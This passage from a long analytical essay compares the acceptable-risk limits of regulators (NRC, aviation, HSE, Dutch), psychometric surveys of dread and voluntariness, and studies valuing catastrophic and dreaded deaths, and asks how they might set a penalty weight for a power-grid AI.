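The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its 1986 safety goals on everyday risks. For people who live near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. Their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. At 1980s American death rates, these limits are about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year.

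The goals are meant to ensure that a nuclear plant adds almost nothing to the dangers its neighbours already face. Oddly, this means a country with more dangerous roads would permit more dangerous reactors. Because the goals concern individual risk, they also don't directly limit how many people one accident may kill. Koessler and colleagues point out that American nuclear regulators use risk thresholds mainly to work out which safety measures are adequate, and less as a test that each decision must pass.

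Aviation regulators based their safety target on the accident record. Earlier airliners had a serious accident about once per million flight-hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a target of 1 serious accident from system failures per 10 million flight-hours. They assumed an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them, which gave the familiar limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour for each.

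The target therefore applies to each failure condition and depends on there being about 100 of them. If an AI could fail catastrophically in 10,000 ways, each with a 1 in a billion chance per hour, every failure condition would meet the aviation target, but the total risk would be 1 in 100,000 per hour. That is about one catastrophe for every 11 years of continuous operation.

### One disaster under seven limits

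Suppose a regulator applied each of these limits to the grid AI, whose failure would kill 1,000 of the region's 10 million residents. If the failure happens, the average resident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, so multiplying an individual risk limit by 10,000 gives the limit on the probability of failure. Extending the British 50-death criterion to 1,000 deaths requires choosing a slope, which sets how quickly the tolerated frequency falls as the death toll rises. The table gives results for both common choices.

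| Limit | Highest permitted yearly chance of the disaster |
|---|---|
| British individual limit for the public | 1 (a disaster every year) |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 100 |
| US nuclear goal for prompt deaths | 1 in 200 |
| British 50-death criterion, α = 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Aviation target, one failure condition | 1 in 114,000 |
| British 50-death criterion, α = 2 | 1 in 2 million |
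| Former Dutch limit for installations | 1 in a billion |

All seven limits come from respected safety regimes, but they differ by a factor of a billion, mostly because some cover individual risk and others cover societal risk. When one system serves millions of people, each person's risk is tiny even if disasters are frequent, so an individual limit would do very little to prevent catastrophe.

The first three rows assume that the danger falls evenly, but HSE assesses the risk to hypothetical people who represent those most exposed. If residents who depend on electric medical equipment had a 1 in 10 chance of dying in the blackout, the British individual limit would cap the probability of the disaster at 1 in 1,000 a year. That cap would still be 100 times looser than the loosest version of the 50-death criterion.

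### What regulators spend to save a life

Regulations also put an implied price on preventing a death. If a rule costs $100 million a year and prevents ten deaths a year, the government has in effect decided that preventing a death is worth at least $10 million. These prices vary greatly across rules, though they would be similar if societies had one consistent tolerance for risk.

*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams et al., 1995) compiles estimates of the cost per year of life saved for more than 500 American measures. Some measures saved more than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for the control of toxic substances. In today's money, the median for toxic substances is around $6 million, about ten times the value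 the Department of Health and Human Services now puts on a year of life.

A year later, Tengs and Graham looked at 185 of these measures, which cost the country about $21 billion a year. They calculated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures could prevent about 60,000 more deaths a year. Zeckhauser and Viscusi had already argued in *Risk Within Reason* that such imbalances make Americans pay too much for smaller gains in health.

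The spread probably overstates the inconsistency of actual policy. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling pointed out that many of the most expensive measures in the data had never taken effect, so the spread partly reflects measures the government declined to adopt. Results for controls on toxic substances also depend heavily on discounting, because the cancers those controls prevent would have appeared decades later. And people may want to spend more on preventing a death from pollution they can't avoid than a death from a risk they chose.

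But this last explanation can be used to justify almost any number after the fact. An AI that inferred its penalty weight from past regulations would get very different weights from hospitals and from chemical rules. If the designer resolved this by giving the AI the highest price on record, it would spend billions on one danger while cheaper ways to save lives went unfunded.

### Public tolerance, feasibility or politics

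HSE says its boundaries came from deliberation and negotiation, and reflect both what people value and what is practicable. There is strong evidence that practicability influenced them. According to Risktec, a safety consultancy, HSE first set the limit for workers at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 because high-risk groups already faced a risk close to that. HSE says that it derived the upper limits for the hardest activities to control, and that they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 21,438 in British construction and 1 in 12,984 in agriculture and forestry, both far below the limit. Because almost every industry already meets the limit, it is weak evidence of how much risk the public would tolerate.

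Limits also depend on how much it costs to avoid the risk. HSE advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if the individual risk is above 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the limit for existing risks to the public. Residents of new and old houses presumably object to the risk equally, but refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs much less than making an existing plant safer or moving its neighbours.

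Politics can make regulation stricter or looser than death rates alone would justify. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government licensed adventure activity centres, a measure it normally reserves for things like explosives and nuclear sites. The historical death rate was low, but public consultation supported the decision. The risk of death from domestic gas averaged 1 in 1.5 million a year, which is within the broadly acceptable region, yet HSE pursued negligent landlords because people were angry that tenants died for lack of a simple check. In both cases the public seems to have cared at least as much about who was responsible as about the probability of death.

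Starr also wrote in his letter to Lederberg that the owners of an expensive plant may demand more safety than the public does, because they want to protect their investment. A low accident rate can therefore reflect the owners' interests. AI developers have a similar incentive when a failure would destroy their business, but a much weaker one when the harm falls on strangers and is hard to trace.

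The limits are still some evidence of what society wants. Jongejan argues that the Dutch limits came from a consensus-based political system and that the government had to pay to make existing sites comply, so they probably reflect a rough balance of costs and benefits. He calls this evidence circumstantial. Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, compared Britain and the Netherlands and found very similar land use and levels of risk, despite different laws and histories. On paper, the Dutch limit for 50 deaths was 500 times stricter than the British one. But British operators had to keep reducing risk below the limit, while Dutch authorities could allow a site to exceed theirs if they justified it. The similar outcomes are better evidence of what the two societies tolerate than either limit is.

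A limit that once matched public opinion can go out of date. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, observed that many Americans had become more worried about risk even as their society spent heavily to make life safer. Other well-known limits had little to do with public opinion from the start. According to Econlib, the American standard of one in a million came from the Food and Drug Administration's search for a figure that was essentially zero. The Environmental Protection Agency applies that standard to a lifetime of exposure to factory emissions, while HSE's one in a million is per year. Assuming a 70-year life, the American limit is about 70 times stricter.

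### Applying these limits to AI

Starr argued that the accident record can be trusted because societies correct their mistakes. Aviation could correct its mistakes because aircraft flew millions of hours and each crash left society and most of the industry intact. Driverless cars can build up a record in a similar way. Catastrophes that have never happened have no accident rate from which to infer an acceptable limit, and after human extinction nobody would be left to correct a limit that was set too high.

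HSE warns that its 50-death criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It may be even less valid for AI, which has less in common with a chemical plant than dams or stadiums do.

A numerical limit also needs a credible risk estimate to compare with it. For Dutch chemical plants, Jonkman and colleagues report that the distance at which risk fell below the limit depended on the analyst and the model, and that results varied by orders of magnitude. The government responded by requiring everyone to use the same model. This made decisions consistent, but it didn't ensure that the estimates were accurate, and it left less room for facts about a particular site. Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates for frontier AI highly unreliable and warn that a strict limit would give companies an incentive to produce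 low estimates.

The number of systems matters as well. The model behind Dutch flood policy starts with a national limit and divides it among N independent sites:

C = (100 × β / (k × √N))²

Here k is the weight on large accidents, usually 3. With β at 0.03 and 1,000 sites, C comes to 1 in 1,000, the same as the limit for chemical installations. With 100,000 copies of an AI, C would fall to 1 in 100,000 for each copy. But the formula assumes that failures are independent. If the copies share a flaw, the regulator would have to treat them all as a single site.

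HSE's procedures for applying its numerical risk limits transfer to AI more easily than the limits themselves. HSE compares new hazards with similar existing ones and demands strict control. When the probability of harm is uncertain, it gives more weight to the possible consequences, especially if they are irreversible, and it does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is none. HSE is also stricter about housing that has not yet been built, and the same distinction applies to AI that has not yet been deployed. If a region refuses to connect an AI to its power grid, it forgoes the savings it hoped for, but removing the AI ten years later, when no one remembers how to run the grid without it, could cause the blackout that the limit was supposed to prevent.

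## What surveys say about dread, voluntariness and acceptable risk

Accident records can't show whether people wanted the risks they lived with, so in 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked them. The 76 respondents were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, in Oregon and husbands of members. The survey covered 30 activities and technologies, from skiing and smoking to vaccinations and nuclear power.

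### How much safer each activity should be

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the survey in 2013 with almost the same wording. Respondents first judged either the benefits or the risks of all 30 activities, counting risk as the chance of death across society. They gave the lowest activity a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a risk score of 200 meant an activity was 20 times as risky as the lowest one.

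Next, all participants said whether the present risk of each activity was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be. The instructions defined an acceptable level as one where extra safety would no longer be worth its cost. Those who thought the risk too high wrote how many times safer the activity would have to be. Dividing the perceived risk by that number gives the acceptable risk. In 2013, for example, motor vehicles had a perceived risk of 50, and the participants who had judged risks wanted them 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was 6.3.

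Last, respondents rated each activity from 1 to 7 on nine qualities:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes immediately or later
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well science understands it
- how far skill or care can prevent harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread
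- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

In a 1978 survey, half of the respondents' judgments were that an activity should be safer, 40% were that its risk was acceptable, and 10% were that it could be riskier. The respondents therefore didn't share Starr's view that society had reached a reasonable balance between risk and benefit. They agreed with him that more useful activities should be allowed to be riskier, but only weakly. The correlation between benefit and acceptable risk was 0.31 to 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

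### Voluntariness and the qualities that come with it

Starr estimated that people accept risks 1,000 times greater when the risks are voluntary. In the 1978 survey, the correlation between voluntariness and perceived risk was only 0.08, compared with 0.64 for dread. The risk people perceive is different from the risk they accept, which was Starr's subject. But in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report that control, familiarity, knowledge, fairness and the potential for catastrophe also seem to affect how much risk people accept for a given benefit.

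Voluntariness is hard to separate from control and personal benefit. Skiers choose their risk, have some control over it and get the enjoyment themselves, while people who live near a reactor may have none of these advantages. In *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) tried to distinguish between these qualities using a larger set of Slovic's data, in which 175 people had rated 90 hazards. When they considered voluntariness alone, a hazard one standard deviation more involuntary than another scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on dread. The figure was −0.03 after they controlled for other qualities, such as fairness, personal benefit and the threat to future generations. They suggest that voluntariness may stand in for fairness or personal benefit. If so, residents might care more about sharing the savings from a grid AI than about whether the utility asked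 them before installing it.

Fox-Glassman and Weber got a different result. In their data, with the other eight qualities held constant, each step towards "involuntary" raised perceived risk by about 10 points, on a scale where the average activity scored 35. In the same calculation, however, activities seemed riskier the more control people had over them. With nine overlapping ratings and only 30 activities, one quality's effect can easily be mistaken for another's. Neither result supports a fixed multiplier for involuntary risks.

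### Dread and unfamiliarity

Researchers deal with the overlap through factor analysis, which looks for ratings that rise and fall together and replaces each group of them with a single score. Some of the 2013 averages show how it works:

| | Kills many at once | Dreaded | Likely to be fatal | Delayed | Unknown to those exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
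| Commercial aviation | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Food colouring | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Bicycles | 2.3 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

A reader who sees aviation's score of 6.0 in the first column can guess that its next two scores are also high, but can't guess the last two. Two numbers per activity therefore hold most of the information in the five columns. Across all 30 activities and nine qualities, two factors accounted for 80% of the variation in 1978 and 84% in 2013.

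Slovic's *Perception of risk* (*Science*, 1987) helped establish the usual names for these factors. Dread combines fear, lack of control, fatal and catastrophic consequences, and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Unfamiliarity, or "unknown risk", covers dangers that are new, delayed, hard to observe and poorly understood. On a map of hazards with these two factors as axes, nuclear power is very high on both in the 1978 data.

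Dread matters more. Slovic and colleagues report that the higher a hazard scores on dread, the riskier laypeople think it is and the more they want strict regulation. Experts' risk ratings mostly follow expected annual deaths.

Some of this difference comes from beliefs about the odds. In *Rating the Risks*, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official safety study at the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and put the odds against it in the coming year at 2 million to 1. Respondents may therefore have feared nuclear power because they expected a disaster, not because they tolerated less risk.

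Slovic and colleagues also used the map to question formulas that weight an accident only by how many people it kills, as F-N limits do. They asked 21 women to rate ten invented accidents. The women's ratings of suffering and grief rose with the number of deaths, but their worry and the effort they wanted to put into prevention depended on whether the accident revealed something new about the danger. A bus skidding on ice reveals little, while a crash caused by badly designed steering in a new car model is a warning about every car of that model. In a second study, 78 students rated how strongly an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning of worse to come. The map's two factors together predicted these ratings with a correlation of 0.92.

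The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor fits this pattern. It killed nobody immediately, yet it led to stricter regulation and large costs for the whole nuclear industry. A harmless failure of an AI running a power grid could have a similar effect if it showed that the operators didn't understand the system. A penalty based only on deaths would be zero for that failure.

### What changed by 2013

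Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 people through an online labour market and used the answers of 75. The new respondents ranked the activities much as the League members had, with correlations of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. The same two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, appeared, but control was now associated mainly with dread, and voluntariness about equally with both. Nuclear power was still among the most dreaded technologies but had become much more familiar, ranking only tenth of 30 for unfamiliarity.

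People had also become more content with the risks, judging them acceptable in 66% of judgments and wanting the activity to be safer in only 26%. Many of the activities had become safer, and people had had 35 more years to get used to them. The change of sample may explain part of the shift too, since the League members were liberal and environmentally minded.

An important finding from 1978, that respondents wanted the largest safety improvements for the activities they thought riskiest, did not replicate in 2013. The link between benefit and acceptable risk also disappeared. But some of the 2013 figures are hard to believe. Respondents who had judged risks wanted skiing and police work to be about 12 times safer, yet thought the risks of handguns and smoking were about right and that pesticides could be riskier. Respondents who had judged benefits also singled out skiing and police work,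 so this is probably not random noise. The numbers may have been matched to the wrong activities. Fox-Glassman and Weber treat them as genuine, but it would be unwise to conclude from them that people no longer want the biggest dangers reduced most.

### Objections to the method

Most of these results are averages, which can hide disagreement. If half the respondents rate a hazard 1 for dread and the other half rate it 7, the average is 4, a rating nobody gave. Slovic and colleagues therefore went back to the individual answers of 95 laypeople. Across hazards, average perceived risk and the average wish to reduce it had a correlation of 0.81. Among individuals judging the same hazard, the correlation was typically about 0.43. Correlations for dread were weaker, reaching 0.20 or more for only 13 of the 30 hazards.

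Slovic and colleagues call this modest support for their theory. They point out that careless answers and differences in how people use the scales weaken individual correlations, and that no correlation can appear where everyone agrees. They also cite a study by Gardner and others that sought out people who disagreed about nuclear power. Its 367 respondents included environmental campaigners, car-wash attendants and nuclear engineers, and it found many of the same relationships. This is good reason to think dread matters to individuals, but the size of its effect on any one person remains uncertain.

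Another objection is that respondents could only rate the qualities the researchers had listed. Johnson and Tversky instead asked people how similar pairs of hazards were, and got a different map. For example, people judged homicide similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the listed qualities were very different from theirs. Similarity judgments have problems too, since people in another study judged nuclear and non-nuclear power to be alike, perhaps just because both produce electricity. Two other studies of similarity produced maps like the one based on ratings. Slovic and colleagues concluded that there is no universal map and that people look at hazards in several ways.

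The samples were also small and far from representative. The repeat survey partly addresses this problem, because a more varied group produced nearly the same ranking. But its members agreed with one another less than the League members had, especially about how much safer each activity should be. A designer would most want to use these safety judgments, but a small sample measures them least reliably.

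The wording of a question can affect people's answers more than any of these factors. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment on how deadly people think influenza is. When asked directly for a death rate, people gave an average of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. When told that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and asked how many die, they gave an answer equivalent to 6 per 100,000, less than one-sixtieth of the first estimate.

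### Where AI falls on these scales

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) applied the rating method to AI, surveying a representative sample of 1,100 people in Germany. Each person rated 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do in the next decade, such as raising living standards or regarding humans as a threat. They rated each statement on six-point scales for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. People thought many of the developments were likely, but often saw them as high in risk and low in benefit.

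Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96.4% of the variation in overall value:

value ≈ 0.710 × benefit − 0.504 × risk

All three quantities are in standard deviations, so their effects can be compared, and benefit had somewhat more influence than risk. The perceived likelihood of a development made no significant difference. The fit is close partly because it concerns the average scores of 71 statements, and averaging removes most of the differences between people. The value scale, from "positive" to "negative", was also nearly the same question as the benefit scale, from "useful" to "useless".

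Brauner and colleagues asked directly about risk and benefit, but not about dread, control or familiarity, so their results don't place AI on Slovic's map. A single position for AI might not mean much anyway. X-rays and nuclear power both involve radiation, yet in *Rating the Risks* people found X-rays more voluntary, more familiar and much less dreaded. A spelling checker and an AI that runs a power grid would presumably be at least as far apart on the map. The grid AI would probably score high on both of Slovic's factors, because it is new, residents can't control it, and its failure could kill many people at once.

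*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), by the same team, compares 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits, and they gave risk less weight relative to benefit in their overall judgments. The two groups broadly agreed about AI in medical diagnosis but not about AI that decides legal cases. A developer who relied on colleagues' ratings would therefore underestimate how much risk matters to the public.

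*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) uses a nationally representative American survey to group people by their views of AI's risks and benefits, rather than treating the average as a typical person. The paper also notes that people who find one kind of technology threatening tend to feel the same about others. Some of what a survey records as fear of AI may therefore be a general wariness of technology.

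Acceptance surveys usually use similar scales. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asked Americans how strongly they support further development of AI, from 1 to 7, and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. In *LLMs for health* (2026), people rated how much they agreed with statements about a health chatbot's risks, such as leaks of private information, and how willing they were to use it. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) asked people how much risk they saw in ten concrete cases and how willing they were to adopt AI in each, because people judge specific situations differently from abstract descriptions.

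These questions don't give a probability of harm, so two people who both choose 4 may be imagining very different odds. They also may not be thinking of catastrophe. Brauner and colleagues cite American research in which most people worried more about concrete problems such as job losses than about existential risk.

### From ratings to a penalty weight

Risk ratings can help a designer decide what an objective should cover. They suggest that people care about fairness, control and future generations as well as deaths, and want small accidents taken seriously when they reveal a poorly understood danger. The ratings also show which uses of AI are likely to meet resistance. Gregory and Mendelsohn found that expected deaths raised perceived risk but had almost no effect on dread, so reducing the deaths expected from an AI might do little to make people less afraid of it.

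But a rating has no fixed unit. Suppose people give a cautious AI 4 for benefit and 2 for risk, and a faster one 6 for benefit and 5 for risk. Subtracting risk from benefit favours the cautious AI, by 2 to 1. If the researcher had labelled the top of the benefit scale 8 instead of 6, the same answers would favour the faster AI, by 3 to 2. Gregory and Mendelsohn point out that a score of 6 is not three times a score of 2. The coefficients for AI in Germany have the same limitation. Dividing 0.504 by 0.710 gives a ratio between two sets of opinions, which doesn't tell us how many dollars of savings would justify one more expected death.

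Gregory and Mendelsohn found that people gave lower risk ratings to things that brought them pleasure or economic gain. The ratings therefore already seem to reflect some of the benefit, so an objective that subtracted rated risk from rated benefit would count that benefit twice.

The "times safer" question comes closest to giving a threshold because its answer is a real ratio, but the threshold also depends on how risky the respondent thinks the AI is now. If two people both want the grid AI to be ten times safer, one who thinks it has a 1 in 10 yearly chance of disaster would accept 1 in 100, while one who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 would accept only 1 in 100,000.

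It is possible to put dread into a formula. Slovic and colleagues describe an index for comparing energy technologies that Fischhoff, Watson and Hope built:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x measures one kind of harm, such as deaths among the public, deaths among workers, illness, dread or unfamiliarity, and each w is that harm's weight. Which technology ranked as riskiest depended on the weights, which users of the index set by their own judgment. Fischhoff, Watson and Hope regarded the choice of what to count as political and thought scientists should not make it alone. Evidence could inform the weight on dread only if researchers asked people how much money or how many other lives they would give up to avoid a dreaded death.

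## Whether dread and mass death change the choices people make

In 1994 British Rail adopted two values for preventing a death, to help decide how much to spend on preventing accidents. It used the value used for roads, about £715,000, for accidents where passengers had a good deal of control, such as falls from a platform, and £2 million, or 2.8 times as much, for accidents that could affect many people with little or no control. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) reports that the higher value was based on experts' judgments of how much to add for dread, catastrophic potential and four other factors. When researchers asked the public instead, most of this added amount disappeared.

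### Trading one kind of death for another

After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground commissioned research. The risk of dying on the Underground was so small that people could not sensibly say what they would pay to reduce it, so the researchers used matching questions. A respondent chose between two schemes that cost the same, one preventing 25–30 deaths in small Underground accidents and the other preventing 25–30 deaths in small road accidents. The researchers then asked how many deaths the road scheme would have to prevent for the two to be equally good. Someone who answers 50 road deaths for 25 Underground deaths values preventing an Underground death twice as highly as preventing a road death.

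In 1994, about 220 people answered these questions in 30 focus groups. Of these, 41% chose the Underground scheme, 15% chose the road scheme, and 44% thought them equally good. On average, respondents gave an Underground death 1.51 times as much weight as a road death. Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, attributed this premium entirely to control, voluntariness and responsibility.

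The Underground premium of 1.51 depends on how one averages ratios. Suppose one person values Underground deaths at twice road deaths and another at half. The average ratio of Underground to road values is 1.25, but so is the average ratio of road to Underground values. The researchers later switched to a method that gives each person's preferred option a score of 1 and the other option a fraction, then compares the average scores. In this example the result is 1, as it should be. The new method cut the Underground premium from 1.51 to 1.16.

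Chilton, Covey and colleagues (2002) used similar questions to compare road deaths with deaths in train accidents, fires at home and fires in public places. The 130 people they interviewed in 1998 placed a lower value on preventing each of the other three kinds of death than on preventing a road death. For rail, the value was 0.83 times the road figure. Soon afterwards, a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people. The researchers then interviewed another 150 people, and the rail ratio rose to 1.003. Among people who travelled at least 1,000 miles a year by train, it was 1.16. The second sample deliberately included more regular rail users, so the crash may not explain the whole increase. In 2003 the rail industry stopped using its higher value and adopted the road figure for all accidents.

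Blame affected people's choices more than dread did. Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, surveyed about 3,000 people in 2006. Respondents gave the death of a drunk passenger who fell from the platform 0.33 times the weight of the death of a responsible passenger in a train accident. For an adult trespasser taking a shortcut, the figure was 0.41. The rail industry kept one value for everyone, apparently because it doubted that it could defend such discounts in law. People who die because an AI mismanages their power grid have done nothing wrong, so these results give no reason to discount their deaths.

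### Why dread adds so little

Respondents to a rating survey can give nuclear power the top score for dread without accepting any trade-off, but in a matching question, giving more weight to preventing one kind of death means letting more people die of another kind. Many respondents are unwilling to do that.

Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2006), in *Dread risks*, found a further reason by separating dread from the size of the risk. They asked 157 people which of two unnamed accidents they would rather make slightly more likely, given how common each already was. The researchers then raised the chosen increase until both options seemed equally bad. Later the respondents made the same kind of choice knowing what the accidents were. The change in their answers measures dread:

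dread of B relative to A = (increase in A / increase in B, accidents named) / (increase in A / increase in B, accidents unnamed)

Suppose a respondent at first finds 10 extra deaths from accident A as bad as 400 from accident B. After she learns that A involves pedestrians and B is a train crash, she finds 10 deaths from A as bad as 200 from B. The ratio of A deaths to B deaths has doubled from 1/40 to 1/20, so her dread of train crashes is 2.

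| Cause of death | Yearly deaths per 50 million people | Dread (pedestrian accident = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Accident at home | 2,000 | 0.81 |
| Car accident | 1,400 | 1.4–1.7 |
| Pedestrian accident | 800 | 1 |
| Fire at home | 400 | 1.45 |
| Hazardous factory | 250 | 1.53 |
| Drowning | 100 | 1.88 |
| Train accident | 40 | 8.65 |
| Fire in a public place | 30 | 5.80 |

The most dreaded accidents in the table are also the rarest. Chilton and colleagues suggest that the effects of dread and rarity cancel out. People dread train crashes far more than car crashes but see little need to make trains safer still. A rough statistical model, fitted to very few data points, gave almost the same value for preventing a rail death (£1.33 million) as a road death (£1.36 million). Nearly all of the rail value came from dread, and about four-fifths of the road value came from how common road deaths are.

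This strong effect of rarity is odd, because someone who only wants to survive should care about the size of the extra risk and hardly at all about which accident it comes from. For that person, if accident A kills 400 in 50 million people a year and accident B kills 10, then 10 more deaths from A are as bad as 10.0001 more from B. But 112 of the 145 people with usable answers tended to raise the rarer risk until its total approached that of the more common one. At the extreme, they treated 400 extra deaths from B as no worse than 10 extra deaths from A.

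Most AI catastrophes would be rare, so a designer has to decide whether to copy people's habit of discounting rare dangers. A multiplier based on people's overall choices is close to 1, partly because of this discount. Treating the discount as a mistake would leave a multiplier closer to the dread figures, which are much less certain. For train accidents, the median was 3.1 and the geometric mean was about 8.6, but a few extreme answers pushed the ordinary average to 14,532.

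Cancer is the main case where a British regulator has favoured a premium. In 1999 HSE argued for valuing the prevention of a cancer death at twice the standard figure. This was a policy recommendation, and Jones-Lee and Spackman give two reasons for caution. Cancer usually involves a long illness, so people may be paying to avoid the illness as well as the death. It also appears years after exposure, and if people discount the future at 3% a year, a delay of about 23 years cancels the doubling. Chilton and colleagues left cancer out of their dread experiment because the suffering before death varies so much.

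### One large accident or many small ones

Only 20% of respondents in the Underground study agreed that 25–30 deaths in a single accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% disagreed. When they had to choose between schemes, 46% preferred to prevent the small accidents and 23% the large ones. A death in a large accident counted 0.98 times as much as one in a small accident, or 0.79 with the newer averaging method. Some of this came from doubts that spending money would prevent large accidents, which have unusual causes that are hard to predict. The 0.79 may therefore understate how bad people think large accidents are. The 2006 rail surveys instead gave large accidents slightly more weight, 1.18 for a large collision caused by a signal failure and 1.11 for a large fire in a tunnel.

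*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviews experiments on catastrophe aversion, a preference for the less variable of two death tolls with the same average. Of the 19 results it lists, three show catastrophe aversion, three are mixed and 13 show the opposite. In one experiment, several hundred students chose between reducing accidents that kill one person and reducing accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the accidents that kill one person.

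Some of these studies fit a formula to people's choices:

badness of an accident with n deaths = n^γ

If γ is 1, only the total number of deaths matters. Rheinberger estimated a γ of 0.84 from choices about road accidents, which makes an accident with five deaths about as bad as 3.9 separate deaths. The former Dutch limit for hazardous installations corresponds to a γ of 2, which makes the same accident as bad as 25 separate deaths. It is hard to explain a gap this wide by any national difference in attitudes between the Dutch public and Rheinberger's respondents.

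There can be good reasons to prefer that people die together. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four that must fly and has four aircraft to choose from, one of which is defective, though nobody knows which. Each person has a 1 in 4 chance of dying however they split up, but if they all take the same plane, none of them is left to grieve. The American president and vice president, by contrast, travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive. A region losing its hospital staff or its engineers in one blackout is more like the second case.

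The exceptions in the review also resemble an AI catastrophe more closely than road accidents do. One was a survey about nuclear accidents that could kill thousands, where respondents considered the death toll but not its probability. Another involved 22 senior French officials, whose caution may have come partly from their responsibility for local safety. In a Swedish study of traffic safety, the public preferred to prevent small accidents, while administrators were evenly divided. Rheinberger's respondents blamed the authorities for repeated small accidents but saw rare large ones as bad luck. They might blame the authorities for a large disaster, however, if the authorities had chosen to install the AI that caused it.

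### Fair shares and large accidents

The fairer option sometimes carries the larger possible disaster. Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that a wish to share risk equally conflicts with catastrophe aversion. Suppose two options each carry one expected death between Ann and Ben. In the first, Ann dies for certain and Ben is safe. In the second, each has an independent 50% chance of dying, which is fairer but creates a 25% chance that both die.

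| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann bears all the risk | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Equal risks | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Sharing the risk is fairer, but it creates a 25% chance of losing both people. If u(n) is the value of an outcome with n deaths, anyone who prefers to share the risk must believe that

¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1)

which simplifies to

u(0) − u(1) > u(1) − u(2)

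Catastrophe aversion requires the second death to matter more than the first. Someone who judges outcomes only by the number of deaths therefore cannot consistently combine it with an attitude that requires the first death to matter more.

Experiments have found both aversion to catastrophe and the opposite preference. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) reports an experiment in which a majority were catastrophe averse. Of 118 people, 100 would sacrifice one unidentified person to save 99 others rather than give each of the 100 an independent 1% risk. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred to share the risk. Keller and Sarin also asked how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. All but one respondent gave everyone the same dose, even though favouring half the islanders would have made the death toll slightly more predictable. Nearly all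 of them chose the option they considered fairer. Some of the apparent preference for large accidents in these experiments may therefore be a preference for fairness.

Rheinberger and Treich point out that Keeney's proof assumes the individual risks are independent. If a coin toss decides whether Ann or Ben dies, each faces the same 50% risk, but they cannot both die. AI developers can sometimes avoid the conflict in a similar way. If each grid runs a different system instead of a copy with a shared flaw, a mass failure becomes far less likely without any resident having to bear a larger risk.

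### Whether extinction is worse than the deaths it causes

The economic models of Jones and Bostrom count extinction only as the deaths of everyone alive. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether the public agrees. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. They classified anyone who chose the second as finding extinction uniquely bad.

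Other participants saw different versions of the question:

| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants will have a far better world | 77% | 67% |

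The British sample had 1,251 people and the American sample had 855. Every version raised the percentage significantly except the sterilisation version in the American sample. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and tend to overlook the future unless someone mentions it. Among people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86% found extinction uniquely bad without any prompt, though only 28 of them answered the version without a prompt.

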